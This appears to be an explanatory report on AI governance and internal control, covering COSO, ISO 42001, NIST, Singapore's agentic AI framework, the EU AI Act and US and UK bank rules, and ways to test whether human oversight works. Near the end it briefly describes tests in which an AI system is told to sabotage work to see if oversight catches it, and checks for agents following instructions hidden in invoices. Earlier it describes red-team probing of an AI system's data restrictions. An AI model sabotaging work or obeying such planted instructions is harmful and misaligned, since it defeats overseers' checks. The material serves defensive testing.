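COSO's control activities include change control over prompts (the instructions given to a model), thresholds and reference documents, a control the accounts office needed for its agent. They also separate the people who configure the AI from those who approve or review its output. Otherwise a clerk could lower the confidence threshold, let a doubtful payment through and then approve it. COSO ties the amount of human checking to how much harm an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to notice.

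For information and communication, the company keeps the prompts, inputs, outputs, sources and model versions that an investigator would later need. Teams also have to tell one another about changes. In one of COSO's examples, a delivery company changed its data format, and fuel surcharges disappeared from another company's cost reports. The second company then added a nightly check for missing fields.

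Monitoring combines continuous measurement with occasional deeper reviews, because a slow decline in accuracy can go unnoticed in routine measurements. The company decides in advance which results will make it retrain the system or return to an earlier version. COSO adds that companies also need to monitor any AI they use for monitoring.

### When does a company rely on AI?

Under COSO's working definition for controls over financial reporting, managers rely on AI when its output is part of their evidence that a control is well designed or works. For example, a manager relies on AI if it matches ledger entries to supporting documents and the manager approves the postings after looking only at its output. COSO does not count it as reliance if the AI only suggests matches and the person responsible repeats the matching on all or some of the items and records the result.

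A human signature does not by itself reduce an organisation's reliance on AI. If a finance manager approves forty invoices from a dashboard without checking them, the organisation relies on the AI as much as if the AI had approved them alone.

A company that relies on AI has to meet the usual standards of evidence for financial reporting. It must record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support its conclusion. If the company does not rely on the AI, COSO allows it to keep proportionately less evidence.

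COSO's example of non-reliance leaves a loophole. If someone repeats 20 of several thousand matches made by AI, the company still depends on the AI for the rest. On a literal reading of the example, however, the company no longer relies on AI and may keep less evidence. KPMG notes that COSO focuses on what reliable AI requires and does not prescribe how to achieve it, so companies and their auditors will have to decide how large a sample is enough.

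COSO lists five ways to gain assurance, which a company can combine:

- People review the output. They might repeat all of the work or only sample the exceptions, according to the risk.
- The company runs the AI on test cases, including unusual ones, to measure its accuracy.
- It compares the output with that of independent models or a fixed calculation.
- Software watches the output continuously for anomalies or gradual change.
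- An outside body reviews or certifies the system.

### The reconciliation that looked the same

One of COSO's examples is an AI agent that reconciles accounts. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and then a sample check.

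Suppose a company reconciles 10,000 items a month this way. The agent posts 9,200 of them without review, and people deal with the other 800. The automatic postings are 99.5 per cent accurate, so 46 are wrong. Then the vendor updates the model and accuracy falls to 98 per cent. The confidence scores stay the same, so the agent still posts 9,200 items, but 184 of them are now wrong.

| Each month | Before the update | After the update |
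|---|---|---|
| Posted automatically | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Sent to a person | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong automatic postings | 46 | 184 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 400 automatic postings | 2 | 8 |

A report on volume contains only the first two rows. Other common indicators might not help either. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends watching transaction volume, transaction size and the percentage of overrides to detect a deteriorating model. In this example, the volume stays the same, the sizes probably do too, and there are no overrides because nobody sees the postings. Deloitte also recommends evaluating accuracy directly, and that measure would change.

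The lighter kind of human review would also miss the problem. If staff sample only the exceptions, they check some of the 800 items that the agent did not post, but all 184 errors are among the 9,200 it posted.

COSO's appendix tells companies to repeat reconciliations by hand periodically, which would reveal the change. If staff rematched a random sample of 400 automatic postings from the original documents, they would expect to find about eight errors instead of two. Running test cases after the update would also work if they resembled the company's real transactions. Comparing the results with another model's might help, but only where that model did not make the same wrong matches.

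In COSO's example, the sample check follows a change to the threshold, but here nobody has changed the threshold. COSO also recommends a review after other changes, including a vendor's, but the company can do one only if it knows about the update. If the vendor gives no notice, the company depends on its regular checks. With a monthly check, it might post 138 extra errors before it notices, and with a quarterly one, up to 414.

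A similar fault appears in one of COSO's own cases. A legal team used AI to find clauses in supplier contracts, and a vendor's update made the software worse at reading scanned pages. The team noticed the fault through quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours of noticing. By then, the fault could have lasted almost three months.

Accuracy can also fall when the AI stays the same. In another case, an accounting team used AI to record expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost. Change control over the AI could not have prevented this, because the change was in the supplier's billing. The team found the omission when it compared that month's expenses with the expected amount, but the accounts still needed an adjustment the following month.

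### What the other frameworks add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation manages its AI. It contains requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving such a system (IEC, 2023). Organisations can obtain a certificate for meeting the standard, but COSO's guidance does not offer one. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI standards, certification is voluntary and certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year.

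A certificate mainly shows that a process exists and that an auditor has examined it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. If the company in the example had a certified process for monitoring its AI that measured only volume, it could still post 184 wrong items a month. Anthropic also holds a certificate, but that does not settle METR's dispute with the company over its evidence on automated research.

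The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary American guide that divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Measuring includes testing AI systems, so an organisation that follows it properly should learn something about results. But the organisation can judge for itself how well it has followed the framework. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA notes that NIST has no official certificate comparable to the ISO one.

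Both frameworks leave the practical design to the user. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) observes that such standards do not specify where software should check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe action or what records are needed to reconstruct a disputed one. An accounts office that adopted either framework would still have to work out that the payment system, not the agent's prompt, should enforce the £5,000 limit.

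The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model helps organisations decide who does the checking. In the reconciliation example, the accounts team runs the agent and repeats a sample of matches each month. The risk team sets the highest acceptable error rate, perhaps 1 per cent, and challenges the accounts team's figures. Internal audit then draws its own sample and repeats those matches from the original documents, because confirming that the accounts team filed twelve monthly reports would show only that a process exists, not whether it works. APRA found that many audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI.

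Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the most specific about AI agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends human approval before an agent takes a high-stakes, irreversible or unusual action. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. As a rule, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

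IMDA, like AWS, prefers limits that software enforces. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer and specifies which employee records the agent can use. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits and records the attempt. This preventive control works even if someone tricks the agent, but it would not catch an error within the ceiling, such as paying two employees each other's salaries.

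Unusually, IMDA also asks organisations to audit the people who approve an agent's actions. It suggests measuring how long they take and how often they override the agent by rejecting or changing what it proposes. A low override rate may mean that they approve everything without looking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Even a perfect reviewer of an agent that is 99.5 per cent accurate would override only one action in 200. The rate is hard to interpret unless the organisation also knows how often the agent is wrong.

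Another of IMDA's cases involves a direct test of a control. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had an AI system that answered staff questions from internal data. Each employee was supposed to see only some of that data. The consultancy Knovel logged in through restricted accounts and tried to get forbidden information with indirect questions, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account meant for property data. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This test could show whether the restrictions worked, whereas a written access policy would have shown only that the company intended to keep the data apart.

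| Framework | What it contributes | Does it test that a process exists or that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's guidance | Detailed controls for each type of use | It recommends testing both, but carries no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system that outsiders can certify | Mainly that a process exists and people follow it |
| NIST framework | A common structure for managing and measuring risk | It includes testing results, but no outsider has to check |
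| Three lines | Separate roles for running, challenging and auditing | Either, depending on what the auditors examine |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on agents and audits of human approval | It recommends testing both, but compliance is voluntary |

IMDA's advice is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the advice.

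### Do the frameworks work?

Some evidence shows that organisations are adopting the frameworks, but very little shows that adoption reduces errors. According to CEPA, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Large technology companies can afford auditors and gain customers by reassuring them, so their certificates are weak evidence about ordinary users of AI. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for the older information security standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers.

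Wider governance of AI also looks patchy. Deloitte cites figures that 25 per cent of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21 per cent have a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These figures are self-reported, and Deloitte sells help with governance. They do not show how many organisations use COSO's guidance, which is less than a year old.

Evidence of the frameworks' effects is even weaker. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, cites research by Biroğul on how adopting ISO/IEC 42001 can improve an organisation's ethical governance practices. Better practices could well reduce errors, but that would have to be measured separately. None of these works reports how many errors got through before and after an organisation adopted a framework, or compares adopters with similar organisations that did not adopt one. COSO's cases do not name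 the companies, so outsiders cannot check them.

IMDA's cases name companies, but several give better figures for output than for control. Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its IT help desk software with an AI agent. For each type of request, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent and does not handle the riskiest 10 per cent. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits some of the requests the agent handled alone.

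This is a sensible design, and the case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees and finished the change in 45 days. However, it does not report how many requests the agent got wrong or what the audits found. Similarly, Cyber Sierra's agent for security questionnaires cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong. The case describes several checks on the agent's answers but does not report how accurate the answers were.

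Experience with ordinary financial controls is another reason for caution. Deloitte describes COSO's general framework as the one companies most commonly use to evaluate controls over financial reporting. Yet most of the companies in Rice and Weber's study failed to acknowledge weak controls at the time of their reporting errors. Managers can use a good framework to decide where to look, but they may not look hard or may prefer not to report what they find.

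### Is it worth the cost?

COSO's appendix suggests four kinds of record for each of its eight types of use, 32 in all, ranging from lists of approved sources to logs of changed settings. For a small firm using a tool to tidy meeting notes, the work of producing them all would outweigh the tool's benefit.

COSO says documentation should be proportionate to the importance of the use and the company's exposure to regulation. It should record what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without cancelling out the efficiency gain. COSO calls this goal "traceability, not paperwork". For meeting notes, a short policy on confidential information might be enough. For a system that posts 9,200 transactions a month, a company needs to know which version of the model posted each one.

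This answer is reasonable, but it depends on someone correctly judging which uses are important. A manager who wants a tool has a reason to rate it low-risk. A company can reduce this problem by having its risk team confirm the rating and reviewing the rating when people start using the output for a new purpose.

Checking results can be inexpensive. If repeating one match takes three minutes, checking all 9,200 automatic postings would take 460 hours a month and leave little reason to automate. Checking 400 a month would take 20 hours, or £7,200 a year at £30 an hour. If the vendor's update came in January and each wrong posting cost £50 to trace and correct, finding the fault after one month instead of twelve would avoid 1,518 errors and save £75,900. In a year without such a fault, the company would spend the £7,200 and learn that the matching had stayed accurate.

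Certification is harder for small firms to justify. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the cost of meeting both the ISO standard and separate European ones, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A small vendor might help its customers more by giving notice of model updates and publishing its test results than by getting certified, though a large customer may still insist on the certificate.

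Companies can also avoid some expense by following Deloitte's advice to agree with their auditors at the start on what evidence they will need. If a company learns at year-end that it should have recorded the model version for each posting, it may be unable to get that information from the vendor, and its staff would have to repeat far more of the matches by hand.

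## What do regulators require, and can more rules weaken control?

A company can ignore COSO's guidance or let an ISO certificate lapse without breaking any law. Regulators can impose legally binding duties, although some of the best-known ones do not apply yet. The duties of the bank that refused the electrician a loan would depend on where it operated.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's credit, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 binds the provider, here the vendor that developed the lending system, and Article 26 binds the deployer, here the bank that uses it.

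The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The case officer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The vendor must also enable him to stay aware of automation bias. The vendor would be in breach if it sold a system whose refusals nobody could reverse, or left the bank unaware that the system judged irregular incomes badly.

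The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law, but it must still assign competent overseers.

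Assigning oversight to a case officer who has no power to overrule a refusal would clearly breach the Act. It is less clear whether allowing four minutes per application would, because the Act requires "necessary support" but sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Bodkin and colleagues add that Article 14 does not specify how well overseers must understand the system. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, with exceptions for police and border control.

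Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. Yet IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which does not show that the case officer has the training or authority to reject the AI's advice.

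Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to address it is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the vendor displays a warning, but the bank decides how many applications the officer must clear in a morning. Skitka's students kept making mistakes even when ordered to verify every instruction, which suggests that a warning would achieve little.

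None of these duties applied in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for systems such as the bank's from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The stated reason in the regulation is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

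If the vendor's system is on the market before December 2027, Article 26 applies only once the system's design changes significantly. The bank could therefore use it for years without having to comply, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Much will depend on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change or as routine maintenance.

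Companies already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of it. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only where countries have set up those authorities.

### The United States

American regulators have issued guidance on model risk since 2011. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the old guidance.

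The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. This is very close to critical oversight, because the experts need to be independent and have enough standing in the bank to bring about the change. The principle also applies to vendors' models, so a bank should test how well a vendor's model performs even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

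But the guidance is not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that departing from it will not "alone" lead to supervisory criticism, so a bank will not be criticised merely for skipping validation. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

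The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional credit score based on income and debts, but not a language model that reads the electrician's bank statements and writes a recommendation, even though the language model is harder to check. Banks have to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for such systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

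Even so, bank examiners were asking about AI during routine inspections by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. The OCC's (2026) framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence" covers lending decisions, human review and independent challenge.

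A bank may therefore face detailed questions about a system that the April guidance excludes. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) thinks examiners already have usable tools. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which excluded AI agents.

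### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so a bank cannot exclude a language model just because its output is text. The authority expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

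These are expectations, not detailed rules, but regulators could cite them in a case against a senior manager under the named-executive regime described earlier.

| | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The vendor and the bank | The bank | The bank and a named senior manager |
| Is a generative lending system covered? | Yes, from December 2027, with an exemption for older systems | Not by the April guidance, though examiners ask about it | Yes, if it counts as a model and the bank is in scope |
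| What could count as a breach? | A case officer without the training or authority to overrule it | Unsafe practices or a violation of law, not departure from the guidance alone | A senior manager's failure to take reasonable steps |

### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Some critics think such duties can reduce the control they are meant to protect. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) distinguishes formal governance, meaning the visible committees, policies and roles, from effective control, meaning the actual power to see, change and stop what an AI system does. Frimpong hypothesises that regulatory pressure can increase formal governance while weakening effective control. The lending system can illustrate the four mechanisms Frimpong proposes.

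Suppose a vendor update makes the system treat every temporary fall in income as permanent. A complaint handler notices the pattern and reports it. The bank has divided responsibility for AI among five departments. Technology runs the system, compliance interprets the rules, legal handles liability, a data team looks after the records and operations issues the decisions. All five receive the report, but none can switch the system off alone. Frimpong calls this the fragmentation of authority.

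The bank also has an AI ethics committee, which is an example of symbolic governance. The bank created it to show regulators that it takes the subject seriously, but the committee can only advise, not veto, so it records the complaint in its minutes.

The third mechanism is that control passes to suppliers. The bank cannot see what the supplier changed or restore the old version, yet it remains accountable for the refusals. Frimpong expects complicated rules to increase dependence on suppliers, because companies buy outside compliance tools and platforms to comply.

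Finally, managers fail to act because they worry that they will be liable whether they wrongly stop the system or leave it running. They wait for a legal opinion and the next committee meeting while the system keeps refusing people.

Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest in complex organisations that depend heavily on vendors and whose overseers have little power to intervene. He does not oppose regulation, but asks regulators to check whether somebody can actually pause a system as well as whether the right committees exist.

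Frimpong acknowledges that the paper is conceptual and tests none of its six propositions. One proposition is also nearly circular, because it predicts "governance inversion effects" in organisations that have a lot of formal governance without a matching concentration of authority, which is almost the definition of inversion. The link to suppliers needs evidence too, since a bank may rent its AI simply because renting costs less than building, whatever the rules require.

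Extra layers may also be worth the delay they cause:

wrong refusals = wrong refusals per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

Suppose the faulty system wrongly refuses 50 people a day. Without formal monitoring, the bank takes 30 days to notice and one day to stop it, which makes 1,550 wrong refusals. New rules require monitoring, so the bank notices after 5 days, but three departments then take 15 days to agree on a pause. The total falls to 1,000, even though the bank takes longer to act once it notices the fault. If agreement took 30 days, the total would rise to 1,750, and the rules would have led to more wrong refusals than having no formal monitoring.

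Dividing authority can also strengthen control, as segregation of duties does, but this depends on whether any one department can stop the system or all must agree. If each of the five departments has an independent 30 per cent chance of wanting to stop a faulty system, the chance of a stop is 83 per cent when one department is enough and 0.2 per cent when all five must agree. Letting any department stop the system would also cause more needless stoppages, but a short pause in lending is usually easier to repair than thousands of wrongly refused loans.

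### Ceremony, ritual and false reassurance

Frimpong's second mechanism has a long history. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate and often keep them separate from the actual work. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) described audits as "rituals of verification". Power later argued that risk-management procedures can multiply without reducing the underlying uncertainty.

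Frimpong goes further than Meyer and Rowan or Power, arguing that under governance inversion a committee does active harm because it takes away or slows somebody's power to act. Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial committee may waste time, but the work carries on without it. Power was concerned with what organisations know, since people may pay more attention to having a defensible file than to the risk itself.

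Rice and Weber's evidence on American companies shows that a company can produce a legally required report on its controls without an honest assessment behind it, but not that the requirement made the controls worse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence on human performance that people cannot do what the policies ask. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. The bank could point to its case officer in the same way. A system it would never run without human review might seem acceptable because he signs each refusal.

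Other critics have applied similar reasoning to the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that there is no evidence human oversight works. That claim is too strong, because reviewers in the experiments described earlier did catch some errors. But they also missed many, so a bank would be wrong to treat its case officer as a complete safeguard.

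Green's argument gives little support for fewer rules. Green would require agencies to do much more than name a reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and get public approval.

### Too many rules, or weak ones?

The facts that seem to support Frimpong may instead show that the rules are too weak. A bank that offers an organisational chart as proof of oversight looks like a case of symbolic governance, but it would probably also be in breach of Article 26. A regulator could test whether the case officer is able to overrule a refusal by asking him to do it on the spot. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has made a related complaint about American supervision and wants regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix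 Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The timing also weakens the case against the AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems have not started, so complying with them cannot have caused current control problems, although some organisations may have added committees in preparation. The weaknesses that APRA found in large Australian companies could have several explanations, because those companies were closely supervised but had few rules specific to AI.

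Elsewhere, staff adopted AI before any rules existed. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One, who worked in a government ministry, reported that 94 per cent of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Any loss of control there is unlikely to have come from the ministry's own AI rules.

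Rules can also be unsuited to the technology they govern. Relins and Birks argue that British police guidance relies on expert evaluation and human review, which suited single-task tools but do not suit general-purpose language models. More guidance of this kind would add paperwork without improving control. Instead of deregulation, Relins and Birks propose pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence, and creating an independent national body to produce it.

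Heavily regulated industries often have clearer controls, which counts against the hypothesis. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that the target was a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Few offices have any comparable target for their AI. In American banking, effective challenge requires the standing to bring about change, which Frimpong's advisory committees lack. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) expects banks that match governance to each model's importance to adopt AI faster than those that treat governance as a compliance exercise, though it advises companies on such matters and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic. None of this proves that regulation produced the better controls.

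Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that trustworthiness depends on whether an organisation's controls fit the authority it gives to AI, so controls can be too strong as well as too weak. Giving an agent great authority with weak controls is dangerous, while requiring three approvals for a tool that tidies meeting notes slows work needlessly. They have not tested this hypothesis either, but it explains how the same rule could help a bank's lending department and hinder its press office.

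Removing duties would also put careful banks at a competitive disadvantage. A rival that answered disputed refusals with a call-centre script could lend more cheaply than a bank that investigated them properly. The disadvantage would be smaller if the law required both banks to have competent people with authority to overturn refusals. However, the duty would have to be enforceable, or the rival could save money by showing these roles on an organisational chart without staffing them properly.

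### What would separate the explanations?

Comparing heavily and lightly regulated organisations would be misleading, because regulators tend to impose the most rules where the risks are greatest. Hospitals and banks might look less in control than advertising agencies even if the rules had helped them. Comparing what each explanation predicts will happen when something changes would be more useful.

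| Explanation | A new duty begins | Regulators enforce it strictly | An advisory committee closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Control gets worse | It gets worse still if companies add more layers | Control improves |
| Ceremony | Little changes | Control improves if regulators test the actual work | Little changes |
| Weak rules | Little changes | Control improves | Little changes |
| Competition | Control improves if rivals must comply too | It improves further | No clear prediction |

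The table needs a measure of control other than the number of committees. It could use the time between the first wrong refusal and someone stopping the system, or the share of wrong refusals that the bank corrects. Frimpong suggests an index of the gap between formal governance and actual control. This could show which organisations have let the two diverge, but not whether regulation caused it.

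Researchers could test the predictions when the European duties begin in December 2027, by measuring both outcomes at European lenders before and after that date and comparing the change with that at similar lenders elsewhere. They could also compare new lending systems with older exempt ones at the same bank, but this would be less reliable because banks might rush their weakest systems into use before the deadline. Comparing American banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold would be of limited use, because the guidance is unenforceable and the results would not cover generative AI.

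The European comparison requires figures from before the duties start. Banks already reorganising to meet those duties may change their controls before anyone measures them, so the comparison can show less the longer researchers wait.

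## How can an organisation test whether it is still in control?

Researchers who want to study the effect of the European duties will need measurements of control from before those duties begin. Any organisation that relies on AI also needs to measure its own control, because a written policy does not show whether its oversight works.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a person into a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes. Its 2026 checklist asks for stricter oversight where the risk is higher. The law firm DLA Piper says the checklist covers logs, performance indicators and operators' authority to suspend the system. But an organisation could choose the number of approvals as its indicator and learn nothing about errors. An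 opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether oversight works.

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm can illustrate the possible tests. It pays bills for other companies and used to handle 6,000 invoices a month. Now an AI agent prepares 20,000 payments a month, and one of eight reviewers must approve each before the money goes out.

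### Planting errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them faulty work and count how many faults they catch. The firm's internal auditor hides 40 faulty invoices among the month's 20,000. Some have a wrong quantity, and others have a new bank account number or repeat an old bill under a new invoice number. Only she knows which invoices are faulty, and she blocks payment on any that reviewers approve.

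Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of the 40, or 45 per cent. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 31 to 60 per cent. If the auditor planted 200 and reviewers caught 90, the range would narrow to between 38 and 52 per cent.

The result also gives an estimate of the errors nobody has found:

real errors in total = real errors caught ÷ catch rate

If reviewers caught 180 real errors that month, there were probably about 400 in total, of which 220 escaped. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number that escaped could be anywhere from 120 to 400. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The auditor can make this more likely by planting copies of errors that got through in the past.

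Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a similar test in *Human review*. It is called "mystery shopping", and the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to find out whether their judgement makes any difference. The GovInsider opinion article *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* adds that reviewers should face realistic failures in their normal working conditions. A reviewer may do much better checking ten invoices in a quiet training room than on a Friday afternoon with 150 waiting.

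The planted invoices should also look like the agent's work. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed AI had made it. If the auditor presented her faulty invoices as a colleague's work, she might overestimate how well reviewers check the agent.

The person running the test has to keep the planted errors rare, because reviewers who find a fault in every tenth invoice will start looking harder than usual. She should also count how often they reject correct invoices, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

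### Defects, permissions and time

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. Five are especially useful for testing oversight, and other organisations could adapt them.

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection tests | How often its oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage the work | Low to moderate | The test may not resemble real work |
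| Defects by level of review | Faults in AI outputs, when they came to light and what review the work had | Low to moderate | Existing checks may miss the faults AI tends to make |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in each major decision | Low to moderate | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Time allocation | Hours spent on each activity, including checking AI outputs | Moderate | Hours do not show how hard people concentrated |
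| Permission lists | What AI may do, and with whose approval | Moderate to high | Actual practice may differ from the list |

Detection tests are like tests that use planted errors, except that an AI system tries to get past the checks. These tests matter more to an AI developer than to a bookkeeping firm, although the firm could test whether its agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice.

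Comparing defect rates by level of review can mislead. Suppose 1.4 per cent of the invoices that reviewers spent at least a minute on later turn out to be wrong, compared with 0.65 per cent of those they approved faster. Reviewers spend longer on invoices that look odd, and these are more likely to be wrong in the first place, so the gap does not show that careful review causes errors. For a fair comparison, the firm has to choose at random which invoices get a full check. Because only about 2 per cent of the agent's invoices contain an error, the firm would need more than 1,000 invoices in each group to detect even a large difference reliably.

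The firm also has to compare invoices of the same age, because it discovers some errors only when a supplier complains months later. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem only after it has developed. Planted errors give an earlier warning because the auditor already knows the right answers.

A permission list is easier to produce, since anyone who sets up an agent has to decide what it can do. The firm's agent may enter invoices in the ledger without approval and pay them after a reviewer approves, but it may never change a supplier's bank details. Chan and colleagues caution that staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without thinking. So the auditor can log in as the agent on a copy of the system and try to change a bank account number. She can also search the real log for actions the list does not allow.

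Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the existing sign-off for high-stakes decisions, with questions such as whether AI drafted the options or whether people adopted its recommendation with little change. They recommend this metric as one of the easier ones to start with, although they rate its feasibility as low to moderate. Collecting the answers is easy, but a company first has to agree on which decisions count as high-stakes.

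An organisation can use the time spent on oversight to detect when thorough checking is impossible, though not to judge how good the checking is. The eight reviewers have 960 hours a month between them. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can check 9,600 invoices a month, or 48 per cent of those they approve. The approval log might also show that they passed 8,000 invoices in under a minute each. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that employees worry about having their screen activity tracked, but the firm needs only the rota and the log for these two figures.

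### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, which Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends measuring, depends on three things at once:

override rate = AI's error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI's error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose the firm's reviewers override 1 per cent of payments, and 0.1 per cent of correct payments set off a false alarm. Very different situations could produce the same 1 per cent override rate.

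| | Good agent, fair review | Poor agent, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 45% | 9% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that escape each month | 220 | 1,820 |

Reviewers who caught 18 of the 40 planted errors almost certainly have a true catch rate above 9 per cent, because at that rate they would almost never catch so many.

A low rate of disagreement with AI can also have legal consequences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as fully automated.

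Averages can also hide the problem. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment processes in which a manager carefully weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because the AI scored them low. The firm should therefore calculate separate rates for payments and refusals, and for each reviewer. ICO's guide on human review also recommends recording the reason for every override, which will show if the agent keeps misreading one supplier's invoices.

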